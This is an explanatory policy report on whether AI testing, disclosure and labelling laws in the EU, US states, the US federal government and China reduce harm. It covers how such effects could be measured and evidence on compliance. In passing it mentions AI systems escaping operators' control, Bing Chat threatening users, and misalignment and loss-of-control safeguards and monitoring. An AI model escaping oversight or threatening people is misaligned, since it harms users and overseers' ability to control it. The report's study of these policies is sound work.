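# Whether government testing, disclosure and labelling rules reduce harm from AI

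## What the rules require: testing, disclosure and labelling

Many new government rules on artificial intelligence (AI) fall into three kinds. A testing rule requires a company that builds AI to check a system for dangerous behaviour. A disclosure rule requires the company to publish, or report to an authority, what it knows about the dangers. A labelling rule requires someone, usually the company that built the system or the person who used it, to mark pictures, sound, video or text as AI-generated. The European Union, China and several American states now have laws of at least one of these kinds. The US federal government dropped the one it had and now relies mostly on promises from companies.

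A mandate is a legal duty backed by a penalty or by an authority that can stop the product. A voluntary commitment, even one a chief executive makes at the White House, is a promise that the company can abandon without legal consequence. The distinction matters in this field because the same measure, such as an outside audit, often appears in a statute in one place and in a pledge in another.

The strictest testing and disclosure laws cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which can write, program and answer questions on nearly any subject. Legislators need a line that a lawyer can apply, so they usually draw it by the amount of computation that went into training. In American laws the line is typically 10^26 arithmetic operations. The EU presumes a "systemic risk" from 10^25, a tenth of that, and can also designate smaller models one by one, a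 difference that CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine such regimes up to June 2026, brings out. Lines of this sort can age badly. If a company found a way to build a dangerous model below the American threshold, legislators would have to pass a new statute to catch it, as Miller, Matilda and PauseAI UK (2026), in *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, point out in a briefing for British politicians. (PauseAI UK campaigns for a pause in AI development, which is worth knowing when its briefing turns from description to criticism.)

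### What each kind of rule is for

Testing rules are meant to reduce harm from what an AI system can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into computers or escaping its operators' control. Much of the testing is red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

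A test reduces harm only if the developer runs it, it reveals the fault, and somebody then fixes the model, delays it or keeps it off the market. Medicines regulators can refuse to approve a drug that fails its trials, but Miller and colleagues found no provision in the European, Californian or New York laws for frontier AI to be evaluated before release by a body with the power to halt it. An executive at the company that got the bad result normally decides what to do about it.

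Disclosure rules often concern the same dangers but address a different problem, which is that a company knows more about its model than anyone else does and has commercial reasons to keep the worst of it quiet. Once the company discloses this information, a regulator can open an inquiry, a hospital can pick another supplier, and an injured person can use the company's own risk assessment in court as evidence of negligence. Most of these laws centre on the safety framework, a company's published account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The protection depends on readers being able to put pressure on the company, so a customer with no alternative supplier and no legal claim can do little with even a frank report.

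Labelling rules are meant to prevent deception, such as a cloned voice that asks a parent for money or an invented video of a candidate. Lawmakers worry most about deepfakes, which are images, sounds or videos made or altered by AI that resemble something real and would falsely appear authentic. An AI label is a notice that people can see, and two kinds of machine-readable signal may support it. A watermark is a signal within the content itself that a detector can find. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to a file about how it was made, most often in a format called C2PA, and it can be lost when the file is passed on. In each case, the hope is that viewers who know how the content was made will believe it less or share it less.

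Labels cannot prevent some harms. A fake nude picture of a real woman injures her even if it is labelled, since the people sharing it may already know that it is fake. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, prohibits the marketing of systems intended to produce realistic intimate material without the depicted person's consent. The prohibition also covers any system from which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. A company can hardly know whether its product falls under that last part without trying to make it produce such material, so the ban works partly as a testing rule. The recitals also allow for red-teaming to check compliance with the parallel ban on child sexual abuse material.

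### The laws at the end of 2026

Five sets of duties matter most.

| Law | Who must do what | Applies from | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers document their models; those whose models pose systemic risk also test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
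| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers put machine-readable marks on AI output; organisations that use AI to make deepfakes disclose the fact | 2 August 2026; for marking by systems already on the market, 2 December 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical incidents | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
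| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers publish a safety framework and follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| China, labelling measures | AI services add visible labels and metadata; platforms check uploads and label them | 1 September 2025 | No fine of their own; regulators apply existing internet laws |

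The EU's law comes nearest to a true testing mandate. It requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming). It applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after it has reached the market, but companies don't need the Commission's approval before a launch.

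The July 2026 amendments did not suspend or defer these duties for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. They did postpone the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in education or critical infrastructure. The European Union said it did this because technical standards had come late and national authorities had been slow to set up the bodies meant to check compliance. A large part of European testing law has therefore been enacted but does not yet apply.

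California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws. Each requires the developer to write its own safety framework, publish it (with redactions if needed) and follow it. Neither sets a minimum standard, so a company that promises very little and does it may comply, while one that skips a demanding test it promised to run breaks the law. Miller and colleagues call this self-certification. But before these laws a developer could rewrite or ignore its framework at will, and now a state attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow what it published.

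The American laws also cover fewer kinds of harm. Both concern catastrophes, which California defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and New York as 100 deaths or the same sum. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. The European rules add large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A model that caused a hundred separate small frauds a day would be more likely to fall under the European law than the Californian one.

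For a developer with €10 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum fine of 3% comes to €300 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation regardless of the company's size. These fines are for breaching the disclosure or testing duty itself. Anyone injured by a model would have to sue under ordinary liability law, which the statutes barely change.

Tougher versions of these rules have failed. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and put duties on computing providers and auditors. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains the shutdown provision. A requirement to hire a third-party evaluator was also added to SB 53 in July 2025 but cut from the final text, and a similar requirement in the first version of RAISE was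 removed after fierce opposition. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. CSIS concludes that the heaviest bills have stalled while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" have passed. If that is right, the laws' effects will be harder to establish, since a company may comply by carrying on as before.

### Marking duties in Europe and China

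Article 50 of the AI Act places separate duties on providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Paragraph 2 requires providers to mark output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as AI-made. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, with allowance for cost and the state of the art. Paragraph 4 requires deployers to tell people that a deepfake is artificial.

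The four-month grace period applied only to the provider's duty, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. It ended on 2 December. The law exempts AI that only assists with standard editing and doesn't substantially change the user's input, as well as systems legally authorised for detecting or prosecuting crime.

How much a provider must do in practice depends on documents of quite different force, which Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, separate carefully. The Act binds. The Commission's Guidelines of 20 July 2026 explain how it reads the Act and create no duties of their own. The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 is voluntary, but a company that signs it accepts much more specific commitments:

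- for most content, both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark
- for free-form text, which cannot reliably hold metadata, a watermark on anything longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one)
- tests of how well the marks survive paraphrase, translation and deliberate attack
- detectors that work with one another by 2 February 2027

The Code is voluntary, and signing it does not prove compliance with Article 50. But a company that does not sign has to explain and document how its own methods satisfy Article 50, may have to compare them with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information from the authorities. These demands can put some pressure on companies to sign.

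China's rules cover platforms and users as well as AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued them in March 2025. AI services must place visible labels on content that could confuse or mislead the public, and must put identifying information in the metadata of the files they generate. Platforms that distribute content must check for that metadata and show users a notice when they find it or detect other signs of AI generation. Users who post such material must declare it. In European law, Article 50 does not require platforms to check for marks or show notices, so an image that its provider has marked correctly can still reach viewers without a visible label.

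### The federal sequence in the United States

The first American federal rule was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Until the department set other criteria, the requirement applied to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to hand over red-team results on matters such as biological weapons, the discovery of software vulnerabilities and whether a model could copy itself.

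As worded, this rule required disclosure to the government alone. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued guidance, a company had to report the relevant red-teaming it had conducted, but the order did not list tests it had to run. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* at the end of January 2024 that the requirement was about to take effect and that companies did not yet have to meet a common testing standard. The requirement lasted less than a year, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025).

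Federal interest revived in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The White House briefly considered making government review compulsory, but the order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), made it voluntary. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they pass it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), none of this authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. Officials finished the framework by its August deadline. Companies remain free to decline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models'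 hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The government did use compulsion once that summer, through trade law. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive that barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. The directive bound Anthropic, but it created no general duty to test and set no standard for other developers.

On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who checks them again, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding",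 but it has no enforcement mechanism, as *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) observed the next day. Congress remained at an impasse over legislation.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. Each company also "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. A company that misses these deadlines breaks no law. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan,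 2026) adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Illinois's S.B. 315, approved in 2026, is the American state law that requires outside evaluation of frontier models.

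## How to tell whether a rule reduced harm

The text of the Illinois statute cannot show whether the law has made anyone safer, yet many comparisons of AI law examine only the text. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the official policies of seven countries and the European Union on whether they cover serious risks and whether the responsible institutions could carry them out. It explicitly does not estimate enforcement success or outcomes.

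To find out how a rule affected harm, an evaluator has to name the harm, choose how to measure it, estimate what would have happened without the rule (the counterfactual), and then check each causal link between the rule and the harm.

### From the rule to the harm

Evaluating a rule requires naming the harm it was meant to reduce, a step people often skip. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to biased decision-making to rogue systems. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) complain in *Mapping AI Policy* that the press called all of it "AI legislation". That category is too broad to evaluate, but one can ask whether a particular law reduced, for example, the number of people who lost money to voice-cloning scams.

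*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template that requires evaluators to state who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. Its example counts the conversations per calendar year in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them. Counting conversations gives evaluators millions of events to work with, rather than the handful they would get by counting deaths, but most of those conversations may have ended without injury.

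The counterfactual is harder to establish because nobody can observe it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines a treatment effect as the difference between an outcome under treatment and the outcome for the same unit without it. A company either was or was not under a legal duty in 2026, so an evaluator has to estimate the outcome in the other case. If a law mirrors existing industry practice, the two outcomes may differ little.

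For a testing rule to reduce harm, companies must comply, the test must catch the fault, someone must act on the result, and the harm must not move to a product the rule doesn't cover. For a labelling rule to reduce harm, the company must mark the content, the mark must survive until a viewer sees a label, the viewer must behave differently as a result, and the deceiver must not switch to a tool that leaves no mark. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends writing out such a causal path for each kind of harm, along with the evidence that would distinguish between possible causes. Otherwise a regulator may target something that merely accompanies the harm instead of its cause.

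Suppose, using invented numbers, that faults in AI products would cause 100 units of harm a year if nobody tested for them, and that a law then requires testing. Companies responsible for 80% of the harm comply. Their tests find 50% of the faults in their products, which account for 40 units of harm. The companies fix 60% of the faults they find, which prevents 24 units. But some users move to products the law doesn't cover and are harmed there, which offsets 10% of the gain and leaves a net reduction of 21.6 units a year.

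0.80 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.216

The law reduces harm by 21.6%, even though every link in the chain is at least 50%. The same calculation can help identify where to spend effort.

| Link | Share in the example | Total reduction if this share rises by 10 points | Total reduction if it reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies comply | 80% | 24.3% | 27.0% |
| Tests find the fault | 50% | 25.9% | 43.2% |
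| Companies fix what they find | 60% | 25.2% | 36.0% |
| Gain survives displacement | 90% | 24.0% | 24.0% |

Perfect enforcement would raise the reduction in harm from 21.6% to 27%, while perfect tests would double it to 43.2%. Because the shares are multiplied together, adding a percentage point to the smallest one, here the detection rate of the tests, always increases the reduction most. Improving compliance may still be the better choice, since raising it by ten points might take only a few letters from a regulator, while raising detection by ten points might take years of research. But legislators should check whether compliance is the smallest share before they double the fines.

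The example overstates the law's effect in one respect, because it assumes that nobody would have tested without it. Suppose instead that companies responsible for half the harm would have tested voluntarily, and just as well. Harm would then have fallen by 13.5% without the law, and the law would account for only the remaining 8.1 percentage points of the reduction.

It also treats the shares as independent, which they probably aren't. The companies that ignore a law may be the ones with the worst products, so if 80% of companies comply, they could account for much less than 80% of the harm. Tests may find mild faults but miss severe ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, warns that results on tests before release do not reliably predict risk in use, a problem it calls the "evaluation gap". Some developers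 also publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run a copy. The report points out that nobody can recall such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards and run it where no one is watching. A strict rule on commercial chatbots could therefore push a determined fraudster towards an open-weight model without preventing the fraud.

### Why incident counts mislead

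The number of reported incidents, the most obvious measure of harm, can easily move in the opposite direction from actual harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI systems fail 100 times in the year before a rule and people detect 30% of the failures, so 30 are reported. The rule reduces failures to 80, but it also requires companies to look for them, which raises the share detected to 60%, so 48 are reported. Reported failures have risen by 60% while actual failures have fallen by 20%. Dividing each year's reports by that year's detection rate would give the actual number of failures, but the detection rates are usually unknown.

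A raw count of incidents is also hard to interpret because, as Mengesha and colleagues explain, it depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use AI, and how often each use does harm. In a study of chatbots and self-harm, they tried to separate these factors. OpenAI had disclosed that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published figures on how often successive models responded badly. Mengesha and colleagues applied these figures to American users of all the main chatbots. They estimated that conversations on the subject rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million.

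Total harm rose about 1.7 times and exposure about threefold, while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to about a third. An evaluator who wants to know whether safeguards improved should look at the share, though a family is right to care that there were 1.6 million more bad conversations. The estimates are rough because they extend one company's numbers to all its rivals. In the study's own uncertainty model, the probability that use had grown while harm per use fell was only 58.6%.

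The results from incident databases for the same two years were much stranger. In the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports that people submit, the researchers found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The number of harms described in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because two entries, one of them based on OpenAI's own disclosure, covered whole populations of users or chatbots. In a second database, run by the OECD, the researchers found 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

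These databases have other distortions. News stories favour the surprising and the controversial, and a single prolific contributor often files many of the reports on one incident, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Public attention to AI can inflate the incident count while usage is growing, which creates a false link between the two. Routine failures, meanwhile, stop being news, and according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), under-reporting is probably the much larger error. Some harms never produce a reportable event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which analyses 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot or slow emotional damage will seldom appear in these databases.

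Mengesha and colleagues point out that a comparison over time can still be valid with biased data if the bias stays the same, because it then cancels out. This reasoning is sensible for ordinary monitoring, but it fails for rules on disclosure and incident reporting, which are meant to change how much gets reported. Evaluating such a rule requires a measure that the rule does not affect, such as a repeated survey of the public, or a sample of conversations that the same people check in the same way before and after the rule takes effect. Even this may be impossible for deliberate harms. Attackers don't identify themselves and failed attacks go unrecorded, so the researchers could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

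### Designs that can isolate an effect

Even a perfect measure of harm would not show why harm changed. The share of self-harm conversations that went badly was falling in 2025 as OpenAI replaced its models. If a law on such conversations had taken effect that summer, a researcher who only compared the share before and after would have attributed all of the improvement to the law, including any that the new models would have brought without it.

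Evaluators usually use a comparison group to separate a rule's effect from changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a state passes a law on voice cloning and frauds fall from 50 to 40 per 100,000 residents, while in a neighbouring state with no such law they fall from 50 to 45. The neighbour's decline of 5 is used as an estimate of what would have happened without the law, and the other 5 is attributed to the law. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that fraud rates in the two states would have changed by the same amount without the law. An evaluator can check whether the rates moved together in earlier years, but can't prove that they would have done so in the year being studied.

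If a rule starts at different times in different places, the places still waiting can serve as a comparison group, even if everyone will eventually be covered. The petition website Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used this gap to estimate the tool's effects. The researchers registered their analysis in advance so that they could not search the data for a result they liked. This was a product launch, but laws often start in stages too. The tool changed the text of petitions but did not change how they fared. A study that looked only at the text would have found a large effect, and a study of an AI law could mislead in the same way if it counted published safety frameworks instead of measuring harm.

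Comparing California with New York is a weak test of their frontier AI laws, even though the laws begin a year apart. Developers sell the same model in both states, and a safety framework published for California is also available to New Yorkers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that governments can confine rules on seat belts, building codes or pesticides within a border, whereas computing technologies cross it. The grace period in Europe's marking duty may allow a slightly better comparison, because for four months the duty applied only to new generators. But new systems differ from old ones in many ways, and a company could mark its older products early.

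A randomised experiment removes most of these worries because it assigns the treatment at random. This method suits labels well. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a preregistered experiment, found that labels made people rate content as less accurate but had no effect on their support for the policy it discussed. Such an experiment tests one link of the chain under good conditions, but it does not measure how often a platform would have shown the label.

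Trial designers distinguish the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being assigned to a treatment whether or not people take it up, from the complier effect, which is the average among those who do. For a law, the intent-to-treat effect covers every company the law applies to, including those that ignore it. An effect of 10 points among compliers becomes 8 points overall if 80% of companies comply, the others gain nothing, and nobody outside the law does the same thing voluntarily. Legislators need the overall effect because some companies will not comply with any law, but the complier effect is more useful to someone who wants to improve the test itself.

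No government will assign frontier developers to regulation at random, and there are too few of them for the results to be very informative. Rare catastrophes are a worse problem, because none of these designs can show whether a rule prevents them. Suppose that without a rule the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and that the rule halves it. (These numbers are invented too.) The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90% without the rule and 95% with it. Ten such years are likely either way, so they provide almost no evidence about whether the rule works, even though it has halved the expected deaths. A single catastrophe would provide little more. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and that this record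 led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

The remaining evidence is indirect. An evaluator can measure the earlier links in the chain from rule to harm, for instance by planting a known fault in a model and seeing whether the required test finds it, or can count near misses. Researchers can also ask experts, often by the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's views between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this method with 272 people. Expert estimates are better than none, but experts have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that analysts give no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, which may well be the case for catastrophic risk.

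### Whether to act before the outcomes are known

If outcome data are missing for new rules and unobtainable for rules against catastrophes, governments might have reason to wait. Governor Newsom made roughly this argument when he vetoed S.B. 1047, writing that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has argued that governments should keep existing regulation unchanged until they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of older computer systems.

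Casper and colleagues reply that this standard can block the rules that would produce the evidence it requires. Companies hold most of the relevant evidence and have little reason to release it, so waiting does not make it more available. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. A company may also avoid creating evidence, since lawyers commonly advise clients not to write down dangers that an opposing attorney could later show to a jury.

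They address this problem by distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, much as a ban on an ingredient limits food makers, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about their work and includes disclosure rules like nutrition labelling. They argue that limited scientific evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but is a reason to introduce documentation duties quickly, because the documents would add to that evidence. They list fifteen such duties, including model registration, independent risk assessment, incident reporting and the labelling of AI content. They answer the objection that these duties would burden developers by saying that the leading companies have already promised to carry out even the most demanding of them.

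This is a strong argument for collecting information, but a weaker one for expecting less harm. If the leading companies would have done what the law requires anyway, its direct effect may be small. It could still be useful by showing which later rules are worth having, but somebody has to measure the harm before the law takes effect, or there will be nothing to compare the new data with.

Bommasani and colleagues reach a similar position, although Rishi Bommasani had earlier co-written one of the appeals for a "high evidentiary standard" that Casper and colleagues attack. Newsom commissioned their report in the month of his veto. Under their "trust but verify" approach, developers, who know their models best, publish what they know about the risks; outside evaluators, protected from being banned or sued for their research, check the claims; and whistleblowers and users' reports of harm fill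 some of the gaps. They also count forecasts and simulations as evidence. They point out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage, and that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled the course of global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

However, the nuclear and climate forecasts used for comparison are based on well-understood physics. There is no comparable theory for predicting what future AI systems will do, so a confident forecast about them is more likely to be wrong.

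Critics of early action also worry that a government in a hurry will lock in bad methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the problem an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can entrench interventions that don't work, and waiting can leave society exposed. Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as a warning against delay, because its designers built the first protocols for a small community of trusted users, and the security flaws remained for decades after the internet outgrew that community. But a poor legal test can last just as long. Casper and colleagues themselves cite research showing that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly track how capable a model is. If a law had required those benchmarks, companies could now pass a safety test by building more capable models.

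The worry therefore applies much more to a statute that names a particular test or threshold than to one that requires companies to disclose whatever tests they ran. Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting officials revise a threshold's number, or replace its metric, as the technology changes.

### What expert panels expect

Without outcome data, some researchers have asked experts which measures they expect to work. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, ran a Delphi study for the research organisation RAND with 24 American experts in AI technology and policy. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the panel judged 11 categories of legal and policy measure by whether they would push developers to make a catastrophe less likely.

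The experts rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and by the last round they had become more sceptical about the feasibility of most of them. They rated incentives to find and disclose risks and voluntary safety standards highest, and mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors lowest. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and the researchers concluded that progress might depend on the states and on voluntary measures.

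*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), an earlier survey, mostly covered whether a measure works when someone carries it out, while the RAND panel also had to consider whether law could bring that about. In the 2024 survey, 76 experts considered 27 measures. For each of four areas of risk, more than 60% agreed that incident reporting, third-party audits before release and risk assessments before release would be effective and technically feasible. This need not contradict the RAND panel's findings, because someone can believe that an outside audit finds dangerous faults and still doubt that a legislature could pass a good law requiring one, or that companies would do more than comply superficially.

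Neither result measures an effect on harm. The RAND panel was also small and entirely American, and it finished its work before California, New York or Illinois had enacted a frontier law, so its members judged the mandatory versions without having seen one in operation.

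## Whether companies do what the rules require

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, has the longest measured record of any AI mandate, and that record is discouraging. The law covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. According to guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer may not use such a tool without a bias audit and a notice to applicants. An independent auditor must repeat the audit every year, and the employer must post the results.

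### Hiring tools in New York City

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023 they checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each one's website and job listings. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

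The researchers explain that the other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law. The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one may need an audit, depending on how their managers use the score, which outsiders can't see. If no audit can be found, the employer may also not use such software, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have posted the report somewhere hard to find.

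It is unknown how many of the 267 employers had to publish an audit. The compliance rate could be anywhere from about 5%, if all of them did, to 100%, if only the 14 that published one did. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell from a missing document whether an employer broke the rule.

They also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using its hiring software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. Whether this change helped applicants depends on how biased the human reviewers are, and no law requires employers to publish that.

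The audits that employers did post may not be representative. Their main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most successful group. If a tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have traditionally suspected discrimination when the ratio is below that level. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, fall below it. Several also said that they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

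The penalties may explain this. An employer that posts nothing risks a fine of at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so a bad result does not itself break a rule, but an applicant's lawyer could use it in a discrimination suit that costs far more. A cautious lawyer might well advise the employer not to post it. The researchers could not prove that employers withheld bad results, but if they did, their absence would explain why the public audits look good.

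The study is limited because its sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, the law had been in effect for only a few months, and the students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent to applicants later. The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public agencies, later examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. His auditors called the system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). City staff had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The state's auditors found 17, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The figures suggest that the city's reviews missed most of the potential violations, but they don't mean that half the companies broke the law, because one company may account for several.

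The city mostly waited for complaints. When the auditors called its 311 hotline to complain about hiring software, 75% of their test calls never reached the department. *Null Compliance* had reported that, as far as its researchers knew, nobody had complained. Better call routing would solve only part of the problem, because applicants who receive no notice don't know there is anything to complain about. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, and those are the employers an enforcement agency most needs to find. The audit made 13 recommendations, and the department has agreed to adopt most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

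### California's first year under SB 53

It is clearer who must comply with California's SB 53, because only a few companies train models large enough to be covered and most of them are well known. Companies instead have discretion over the safety framework, which each writes for itself.

Two of the largest developers responded to the law by writing a second safety document and keeping the one they already had. Anthropic, which already had the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy, published a Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and added a Frontier Governance Framework in May.

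The first dispute arose within weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February, and six days later the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused the company of ignoring its own framework, according to Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026). Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives the fullest account, but it comes from the Midas Project and so presents the accuser's version.

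GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning it could give substantial help to an attacker. The Midas Project reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for any model with that rating, in case the model uses its skills in ways its developers did not intend. OpenAI mentioned "activating associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report, but conceded later in the report that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

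OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own over long periods, and that it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the framework.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as safety policy, since a model that loses track of its task after a few minutes is less likely to carry out a long attack unaided. But a safeguard that depends on an ability the company can't measure will never take effect. A more careful framework would assume the ability is present until a test rules it out. As Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released. The attorney general could have asked a court to settle this one afterwards, but no penalty under SB 53 appears to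 have followed.

The Midas Project's next allegations, which were easier to check, concerned OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. In it, OpenAI promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the documents OpenAI published with the preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra mentioned no tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. The Midas Project replied that the older framework contains no assessment for loss of control.

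An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, but anyone can check whether the tiers appear in the documents. This dispute therefore doesn't depend on what a sentence was meant to say.

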